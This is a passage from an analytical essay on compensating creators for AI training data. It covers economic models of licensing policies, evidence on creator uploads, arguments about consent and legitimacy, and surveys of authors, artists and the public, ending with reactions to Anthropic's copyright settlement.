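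Earlier changes to copyright support this distinction. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. By contrast, Peukert reports that when Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 extended existing copyrights, book prices rose and creators produced little or no additional work.

The argument is strong but incomplete, because payment for old works can affect new ones in two ways. Many writers live on income from earlier books while they write the next, and Peukert acknowledges that this may matter. People also base their expectations on how others were treated. If developers never pay for anything they took before 2026, a novelist may doubt that they will pay for what they take in 2030. A single payment that everyone regards as a one-off would do little to change such expectations, but an established practice of paying retroactively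 might.

The argument that retroactive payment won't produce new work is also about efficiency, so it doesn't show that nothing is owed. If a developer owes a publisher for pirated books, it still owes the money even if paying will produce no more books.

### Peukert's model of four policies

Peukert uses an economic model to compare ways of governing AI training. In slightly simplified notation, the value of AI to its users depends on

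A = σ^γ × S × min(1, N / λS)^m

Here S is the stock of existing works, σ is the share developers may use, and N is the number of new works in each period. The stock goes out of date at rate λ, so developers need λS new works per period to keep it fresh. If N falls below λS, AI becomes less useful, and m determines how quickly. If γ is greater than 1, losing some works hurts more than proportionally, because the remaining ones represent the whole less well.

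A royalty on AI revenue can pay for new works, but it also raises the price of AI. In the economic model, the best royalty is therefore roughly the lowest one that keeps the stock of works current. A higher rate gives creators more money but discourages some people from using AI, without making AI any better.

Peukert adds up the benefits to users, AI companies and creators, then subtracts the cost of the extra works and of running the scheme. The results are for one year in the United States.

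| Policy | Total benefit | What creators keep from royalties after the cost of extra works |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
| Licensing market, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Exception without payment | $79.8 billion | Nothing |
| Exception with an opt-out | $73.9 billion | Nothing |

Under the statutory licence, creators would receive about $2.2 billion in royalties and spend nearly all of it making extra works. The remaining $3 million would give half a million creators $6 each. Running the scheme would cost $243 million, about eighty times what creators would keep. Users would gain $96.7 billion and AI companies $2.3 billion.

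Peukert says the licence should work this way because it covers creators' costs without overpaying them. Creators may disagree, since moving from the licensing market to the statutory licence would increase the total by $14.2 billion but cost them $32.2 billion. The total counts a dollar for a chatbot user the same as a dollar for a creator, so it cannot show who should get the money.

### What the ranking depends on

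Whether a statutory licence ranks above a free exception depends mainly on how many works creators would stop making if nobody paid them. Peukert uses a drop of 21%, taken from a study of one photography site. With m set at 0.5, total benefit falls roughly in proportion to the shortfall in new works, so the 21% figure accounts for almost all of the $19 billion gap between the two policies. If unpaid creators made as many works as before, the exception would do slightly better than the licence, because there would be no royalties to collect.

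The differences among the remaining policies depend on other assumptions. The licensing market does badly partly because few people join it. In the data Peukert uses, about 7 in 10,000 rightsholders actively allowed training and about 2 in 100 opted out. Even those few opt-outs lower the total by $5.9 billion, because γ is 2.88 and the missing works make the data less representative. The model also assumes that a text loses half its value in roughly four years, which may be too fast for novels and is certainly too slow for news.

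Two of the inputs look particularly doubtful. Peukert puts the cost of a new work at $1.64, based on an estimate for songs, which is far too low for a novel. A higher cost would require a higher royalty and reduce the licence's advantage. The model also treats AI as an almost perfectly competitive industry with American revenue of about $2.25 billion a year. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion worldwide in one quarter of 2026. Users may well value AI more now too, so the ranking of the options could stay the same, but the dollar amounts are out of date.

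Peukert acknowledges that the advantage shrinks when AI companies face less competition, when the scheme is expensive to run, or when works cost more to make. Peukert presents the numbers as illustrations, not policy advice, and provides an online tool for changing them. The study also finds that setting the royalty slightly too high does less harm than setting it too low, because a low royalty lets the data go stale. A regulator unsure of the right rate therefore has reason to err slightly high.

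### Whether creators upload less

Peukert summarises four studies of image platforms, and they suggest that AI reduces how much creators upload, mostly by about 20%. Only two of the studies concern the use of people's work for training.

Lin (2024) found that new digital art fell by 21% on an art platform that used its members' work for training and stayed stable on a comparison platform. Peukert et al. (2025) studied Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free, which released a set of photographs for commercial AI research in 2020. Photographers whose pictures were included later uploaded roughly 20% fewer pictures than those whose work was left out, and their new pictures were less novel and varied. The estimate used in the paper's model covers the period after August 2022, when image generators had become widely available, so some of the drop may reflect the combination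 of having been used for training and facing competition from these generators.

The remaining studies concern competition from AI images. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that users contributed less after one platform introduced generative AI, while contributions rose at a rival that banned it. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a stock photo platform began accepting AI-generated ones. New sellers arrived with AI images, and customers gained from the greater variety and quality.

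Paying creators for training data would not remove competition from AI images. A photographer who would stop uploading because buyers prefer those images may still stop after being paid for old photographs. Uploads to one site can also fall without people taking fewer photographs. The increase at the rival platform in Huang and colleagues' study suggests that some people switched platforms.

None of these studies tested whether payment would bring the uploads back. The Unsplash evidence is hard to apply to this question because its photographers were already working for free and may have cared more about consent or credit than money. Research on other art suggests that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. But payment can weaken people's own motivation for activities such as volunteering and giving blood, and forum posters may be more like blood donors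 than professional photographers in this respect.

### How payment can increase displacement

Paying creators can also lead a platform to replace more of their sales with AI. Luo and colleagues show this with a model of a stock image site that sells both creators' pictures and pictures made by an AI trained on them, and sets the prices of both. The AI needs data from two creators, one of higher quality than the other. Each creator leaves and takes their data with them if their income doesn't cover their costs.

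If the site doesn't pay creators for training its AI, they earn money only by selling their pictures. The site has to keep those pictures cheap enough to sell, or the weaker creator will leave and the AI will get worse. If the site shares its AI revenue with creators, the weaker creator can afford to stay without selling anything. The site can then raise the price of human-made pictures and move customers to the AI.

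Luo and colleagues illustrate this with one set of values. With those values, their formulas give the following results, with prices in the model's own units.

| | Before AI | AI, creators unpaid | AI, creators paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers who buy an AI picture | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
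| Price of a creator's picture | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Paying creators raises the price of human-made pictures but doesn't change the AI's quality or price. Both creators earn more, and the weaker one's income before costs rises almost fifteenfold, although nobody buys that creator's pictures any more. Customers are worse off because human-made pictures cost more and the site charges customers the full amount that AI pictures are worth to them.

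Artists in this model can therefore be displaced without becoming poor. An illustrator might accept a good income from supplying training data, or might hate the idea of drawing only for a machine. A policy meant to keep people buying human-made art could easily fail even if it paid artists.

The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. The site protects their sales only because losing a creator would damage its AI, as it might if training licences expired or if the AI needed a steady supply of new pictures. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would probably be weaker if the site had permanent rights to the old pictures. The site would then have less reason to protect creators' sales, so payment would remove less protection.

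For the same reason, the result may not apply to a one-off payment for past training. An author who receives $3,000 for a book cannot remove it from an existing model, and the payment doesn't depend on staying with a platform. Anthropic doesn't set the price of novels, so it could not push readers towards AI by making novels expensive. The result is more relevant to companies such as Shutterstock and Adobe, which sell both human-made and AI-generated images and pay contributors repeatedly.

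Payment can have the opposite effect on a different kind of platform. In Chaimanowong's model, the platform does not sell its own AI pictures. Its members either make work by hand or generate it with AI for free. Without intervention, they flood some subjects with AI material and neglect others, and the audience loses interest. By sharing some of its revenue with creators of the most valuable material, the platform gets more handmade work and can increase its own profit. What to pay therefore depends partly on who sells the AI's output and whether that seller also controls the price of human work.

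### A market that pays too little for originality

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that stronger copyright, which lets creators charge for training, would not be enough to support new work, even if creators and developers could negotiate at no cost.

In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, one AI company buys work from many creators and combines it to answer users' questions. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality. As the only buyer, the company can hold down the price. In a simplified example, suppose each unit of quality is worth $10 to the company, and producing k units costs a creator k²/2 dollars. The best amount for society is 10 units, since the tenth costs about as much as it is worth. But if the company offers p dollars a unit, creators supply p units, and its profit of 10p − p² is highest when it pays $5. It therefore gets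 5 units, half the ideal amount. In the full model, the quality of the AI's output is also exactly half of what would be best.

Overlap between works lowers the price further. A journalist who sells an article about an election also reveals much of what other journalists know about it, so the company has less reason to pay them. Farboodi and colleagues call this information leakage. An individual right to refuse does not solve the problem, because a journalist who refuses still loses value when others sell.

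Farboodi and colleagues also find an "originality penalty". Highly original creators produce only about half the ideal quality for their work, while creators whose work closely follows the crowd nearly reach theirs, because the ideal for such repetitive work is low. This gap can arise even if the company pays original creators no less per unit, because underpayment does more damage where more effort would have been worthwhile. They suspect that original creators would eventually give up and that AI trained increasingly on its own output would get worse, but they have not yet proved this.

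Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for creators together. AI companies would pay it a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each additional amount of data, so they would have little reason to use less. The intermediary would then pay each creator

payment = (1 − τ) × R + g × o × C

where R is what the creator's work earned from use, τ is a small tax on those earnings, o is a score for originality, C is the cost of making the work, and g sets the size of the bonus. Suppose τ is 10%, g is 0.2, and two works each cost $500 to make. A conventional one earns $1,000 and scores 0.1 for originality, so its creator receives $910. An unusual one earns $100 and scores 0.9, so its creator receives $180, nearly twice what it earned. The tax raises $110 and the bonuses cost $100.

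Creators of conventional work would usually be the majority and could vote to abolish the bonus. Farboodi and colleagues therefore consider giving more votes to people whose work is unusual or has lasting value. They describe the whole design as tentative, and it assumes that the intermediary knows everyone's costs and can measure originality. Creators would have an obvious reason to exaggerate their costs and to game the measure of originality. The high access fee would also be a serious obstacle for new AI companies, unless the intermediary based it on revenue.

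Retroactive payments could initially fund bonuses for new works, which would answer Peukert's objection that paying for old works produces nothing new. But the people who made the old works would then be paying for other people's new ones, which would be unfair to an author with a valid legal claim. Using unclaimed money this way is more reasonable, as is using a general levy that was never meant to settle individual debts.

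## Whether payment makes advanced AI more legitimate

A payment that changes nobody's behaviour might still make AI more legitimate. An institution has normative legitimacy if it deserves its standing, whatever people think of it, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it deserves that standing. A developer could treat every contributor fairly and still be widely hated, or treat contributors badly and win over the public through advertising. Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy, so deciding whether payment increases normative legitimacy requires moral argument.

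Contributors mostly object to how a developer made its model, while many other people worry about the power the developer gets from owning it. Fair payment for training data could justify how the developer made the model without justifying everything the developer can now do with it. Similarly, someone who honestly buys the only well in a desert town rightfully owns it, but the neighbours can still object to one person controlling their water.

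### Whether later payment repairs the wrong

A developer who wrongly copied a novel can make up the owner's financial loss by paying afterwards, but can't give back the chance to refuse. The simplest argument for payment, that it puts things right, leaves out this second loss. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting what people own. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing needs the owner's agreement first. Under a liability rule, they can take it and pay a price that a court sets. Retroactive compensation treats the novel as if only a liability rule had protected it.

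Nozick noticed a further problem with letting people take things and pay afterwards, which is that the taker can keep all the gains from the exchange. Suppose an author would have licensed a novel for as little as $1,000, and the license was worth $5,000 to the developer. They might have agreed on $3,000. If the developer takes the novel and later pays $1,000, the author is no worse off than before, but the developer keeps the whole $4,000 gain. So a payment meant to repair the wrong should usually be higher than the lowest price the owner would have accepted.

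People also tend to expect a wrongdoer to admit the wrong. The Havasupai got an apology as well as money. But NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that Anthropic's deputy general counsel responded to the final approval of the company's settlement by repeating that training on books is fair use. That position is consistent with the settlement, which was over pirated copies. But an author who thinks the training itself was wrong has received money from a company that still denies that it was.

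### Whether taking the money means agreeing

Another argument is that contributors approve the use of their data by accepting payment for it, which lawyers call ratification. If someone sells a friend's car without asking, and the friend knowingly keeps the proceeds, a court may treat the friend as having approved the sale. But the friend could have refused the money and demanded the car. Sending back Anthropic's cheque doesn't undo the use of an author's work, so keeping it shows only that the author would rather have the money than not.

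Some writers worry that accepting payment would imply approval. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects royalties for British writers, asked its members about AI in 2024. In ALCS's *A Brave New World*, one writer wondered whether accepting compensation would feel like "condoning something I strongly disagree with". Another insisted it could only be "compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence". The second writer is right about past use, because people can sign a release without approving of what the other side did.

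Accepting money is much better evidence of agreement when a contributor could have refused and knew what the buyer planned to do. Authors who opted in to HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft agreed in this sense. A participant in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* didn't mind AI training on work that someone else had already paid for and owned. But that participant had sold the rights willingly, which is quite different from being paid years after a company copied the work.

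### Whether contributors would have agreed if asked

A developer could argue that most contributors would have agreed to the amount they are now getting. But the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Hypothetical agreement does justify treating an unconscious patient, but only because the doctor can't ask, and developers could at least have asked the large publishers.

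The prediction also seems to be wrong for many authors. In *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024. Of these, 79% would not allow training on their existing works, even if paid. Among those who would allow it, 76% wanted money, and half of that group would not accept less than $1,000 per work. If the other 24% needed no money, an offer of $1,000 would have persuaded about 13% of the whole sample, and an offer of $10,000 about 19%.

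Members chose whether to answer, and people don't always do what they say they would. In a survey of the British fiction industry, 93% of novelists said they would probably or definitely opt their work out of AI training, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Only about 1% of Shutterstock's contributors have opted out. Photographers may behave differently from novelists, and Shutterstock pays them, but the gap suggests that many people who object in a survey would never opt out, and their failure to do so wouldn't mean they agree.

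The forum poster would more plausibly have agreed, because they wrote answers for strangers to use. But someone can be glad to help strangers for free and unwilling to help a company that charges for the answers.

### Paying people who cannot refuse

In *AI Licensing*, the Authors Guild calls for licences that rightsholders can turn down. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) likewise describes consent and control as a prerequisite for compensation. By this standard, a statutory licence does not amount to authors' consent, however much developers pay.

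A practice can also be legitimate without consent. Governments sometimes force people to sell their homes to make way for a railway. Many people accept this because elected legislators authorised it for a public purpose, and because the owners get a fair price and can go to court. A statutory licence for training could meet the same conditions, but a developer that copies books and later offers to pay cannot meet them by itself, since it alone decided that the copying was worthwhile.

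This is the best moral argument for a statutory licence, but it has limits. A Brazilian novelist cannot vote in the American elections that would decide the price of using the novel. Legislators would also have to show that the licence served the public and not just a few companies. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, complain that technology firms have undermined authors' control over their works. A statutory licence would pay those authors without restoring that control.

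### Silence in a class action

In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), a dispute about interest on gas royalties, the US Supreme Court held that courts can bind class members who never opted in, as long as they had proper notice and a chance to opt out. About 3,400 of the roughly 33,000 royalty owners had opted out.

Courts need such a rule because settling thousands of small claims together would be almost impossible without it. But being bound by an agreement is different from agreeing to it. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for their consent, have enough time and an easy way to object, and would not face very serious consequences for objecting.

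Anthropic's settlement met most of these conditions for owners who understood the notice, which Laura Esquivel, for one, did not. It did worse at making it easy to object, because an owner who opted out could get money only by suing a very rich company separately. Silence was therefore, at best, a weak acceptance of the terms for ending a legal claim. It can't show that owners approved of the copying, because nobody asked them about that.

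### People who were never eligible

All but one of these arguments fail completely for people the settlement left out. If an author's pirated book was not registered by the deadline, no payment has repaired any wrong done to that author, who has accepted no money and had nothing to opt out of. The same is true of the forum poster and the person in the photograph.

Only the argument from hypothetical agreement could cover them, and it is weakest for the person in the photograph, who never chose to publish anything. Legislators could include these people in a levy or a fund without asking each of them, for the same reasons that can justify a compulsory purchase. Until they do, paying book owners improves a developer's standing with few people other than those owners.

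### Objections that have little to do with data

Most people's doubts about AI mainly concern issues other than training data. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, and that most expected it to reduce the number of jobs. A month later, a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll found concern about AI in workplaces, politics and the military, and about data centres.

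Many people in Britain worry about who has power over AI. *UK Compass* combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults. One participant, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." A summary of the same research, *UK AI Compass*, describes a public wary of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future, and concludes that people care most about who gets to decide. Paying people for their training data would not give them a say in those decisions.

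Payment could still help with some of these worries. It could partly replace the income that people lose when they lose work, but only if they were also contributors or the payer included them for other reasons. Licences can limit what a model produces. Contributors who bargain together could demand audits or a vote on certain uses, much as two of Henrietta Lacks's relatives help decide which scientists see her genome data. A benefit-sharing fund could pay for independent safety tests.

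Paying people for their data would not make a dangerous model acceptable. A developer could license every book it trained on and still sell a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Patients would bear that risk whether or not they had written anything, and authors have no right to accept it for them. Regular payments could make the problem slightly worse by giving authors, like the people with a stake in Clearview, a reason to oppose rules that would slow sales.

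### What creators ask for

Surveys consistently show that creators want to be asked and paid, but the share who would give permission varies. The table includes the surveys already mentioned and a small one of New Zealand writers and publishers, CLNZ's *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025).

| Survey | Who answered | When | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCS | 13,574 British writers and literary estates | June–August 2024 | 92% would want payment for past training; 91% thought developers should ask permission; 81% would join a collective licence |
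| Liang and colleagues | 419 Australian authors and illustrators | November–December 2024 | 91% called unpaid training unfair; 79% would refuse it for existing works and 77% for future works, even if paid |
| CLNZ | 120 New Zealand writers and publishers | November 2024–January 2025 | 77% would want payment for past training; 55% would want payment in future |
| University of Cambridge | 258 British novelists and 74 agents and publishing staff | February–May 2025 | 86% preferred a system in which developers ask first and pay |

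ALCS found that 92% of British writers want payment for training, while Liang and colleagues found that 79% of Australian writers would refuse it at any price. These findings are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. ALCS told writers to assume that training had already happened, so they could choose only between money and no money. Liang and colleagues asked whether writers would allow it. A writer can consistently refuse permission and still want compensation if their work is used anyway.

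The New Zealand survey was small, but the same people answered questions about past and future use. Support for payment fell from 77% for past use to 55% for future use, where another 30% were unsure or said it depended on the circumstances. A demand for back pay is therefore poor evidence that authors would license their next book. The 81% support for joining ALCS's collective licence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the question concerned cases where licensing each work separately was impractical, and because ALCS would run the licence and so has an interest in the answer.

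In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), about half of the visual artists said they didn't need compensation but cared about who profited. The most popular choice, at 23%, was to take no money as long as for-profit companies made none from the art either. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports very similar answers from 252 artists, though the two papers probably draw on some of the same people. Only 9% of the 252 chose a flat fee. A one-off payment from a profitable company would be close to the opposite of what many of these artists wanted.

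Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. Almost half the artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* saw AI art models as a positive development. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 99% of 378 professionals disliked generative AI, but the researchers had recruited them through flyers at an artists' convention and through trusted contacts. Most of the queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) would rather refuse AI training on their work altogether. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025), most of more than 850 academic book authors did not oppose generative AI but strongly favoured consent, attribution and compensation.

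### Where the 88% figure comes from

The opening of *Dream machine* cites a figure that comes up often in this debate, "the 88% of UK creators demanding licensing in all cases". A later footnote describes the figure more accurately, as a share of online responses to a government consultation.

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the results of a consultation on four policies, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 10,112 responses through an online form. Of these, 88% supported requiring licences in all cases and 7% wanted no change to the law. Only 3% chose the government's own preference, an exception with an opt-out, and 0.5% chose a broad exception without one.

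Anyone could respond, including AI developers, academics and lawyers, so the 3% figure describes neither creators alone nor the public. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* wrongly presented it as a share of the public in its headline. The government says the result partly reflects the large response from individual creators and the creative industries.

More than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses, including those sent by email, used templates from campaign groups. These don't explain the result, because removing 3,000 responses would lower the figure only from 88% to about 83%, even if all of them had come through the online form and supported licensing. The more serious problem is that people with strong views are much more likely to answer a consultation. The 88% is good evidence that creators mobilised against the government's plan, but it doesn't show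 how many would accept payment for past training, because the options concerned what the law should require in future.

### What the public says

Public poll results depend heavily on the wording and on who pays for the poll. A YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults found that 67% favoured making companies pay content creators for material the companies had used, while 9% did not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. Cambridge University Press & Assessment commissioned the survey.

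In February 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, published a poll with results more favorable to developers. Supporters of letting AI models learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among people who use AI (CCIA, 2026). Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) quotes the group's London head as saying that voters would support copyright reform.

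The two results are compatible. The term "content creators" brings to mind people who need an income, while "learning" from websites and blogs sounds harmless. CCIA's summary of its question doesn't mention money or consent, so someone could easily support both learning and payment.

When the question does mention consent, opposition can be overwhelming. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether companies should be able to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Even among the AI practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact percentages may not apply to the wider population.

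### Why an offer of money can calm people or offend them

Research on procedural justice suggests that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly tended to see those authorities as more legitimate, even when the outcome was unfavorable.

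In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), students worked towards targets that an experimenter set. Some could comment before the experimenter decided, some only after the decision was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Consulting contributors about a retroactive payment might therefore improve their opinion of a developer somewhat, though less than asking them before training would have.

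Offering money can also reduce support. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to 24.6%. Some residents had apparently seen acceptance as a civic duty, and the money made it look more like taking a bribe.

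The effect can be stronger when people hold something sacred. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among those who refused on principle to trade away things such as land or the right of return, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. Few authors feel that strongly about their past work, but some describe it in similar terms. Participants in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, often talked about art as having a soul.

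These studies concerned offers to give something up in future, whereas a developer that pays late has already taken the data. A late payment may cause less offence if the developer presents it as compensation for a wrong rather than as the fair price of a deal. Having a choice probably matters too. One artist in the "AI blender" study said adding an opt-out now would not help, because developers could not be trusted to respect it. By contrast, novice artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) linked their willingness to use AI features to permission and pay.

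The closest evidence on whether payment changes how people respond to AI comes from shoppers. Schweidel (2024), in *Generative AI and Artists*, considers compensating artists from sales of AI-generated products. Emory Business' *AI Art* (2024) reports that consumers would pay more for a product if they knew the artist would be paid, and preferred payment for each use to a flat fee for training. But willingness to pay for a product is different from trust in the company that made the model. To test trust directly, researchers could tell randomly chosen people that a developer had paid contributors, tell others that it had not, and ask both groups how much they trusted the developer. They should also vary whether contributors could refuse, since consent and payment often come together in real deals. None of the surveys described here did this.

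### How authors reacted to Anthropic's money

The lead authors in the Anthropic case have mixed feelings about the result. In July 2026, Charles Graeber told NPR he was proud that a "ragtag bunch of authors" had got a meaningful sum out of such a large company, and said the money reaffirmed that piracy is a crime. He expected about $3,100 for each of two books, but said he was "much poorer for this settlement" after more than two years of travel and discussion, during which he had turned down other jobs.

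Andrea Bartz hoped the lawsuit would be the first of many steps towards a fairer environment for creative workers, but still thought AI companies were trying to put authors out of work. Bartz also wanted an international AI treaty similar to a nuclear non-proliferation agreement. For both of them, the payment seems to have settled a dispute about piracy without making the industry's behaviour acceptable. They are only two people, and they knew far more about the case than most class members.

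Anthropic pointed to the high claim rate when NPR asked about the settlement. That rate is strong evidence that the administrator reached the owners, but very weak evidence of what they think of the company. Owners had to fill in a form to claim a typical share of about $1,560 a book, so even those who despised the settlement had good reason to do it. A better measure of their opinion would be how many authors who took the money would license their next book to Anthropic.
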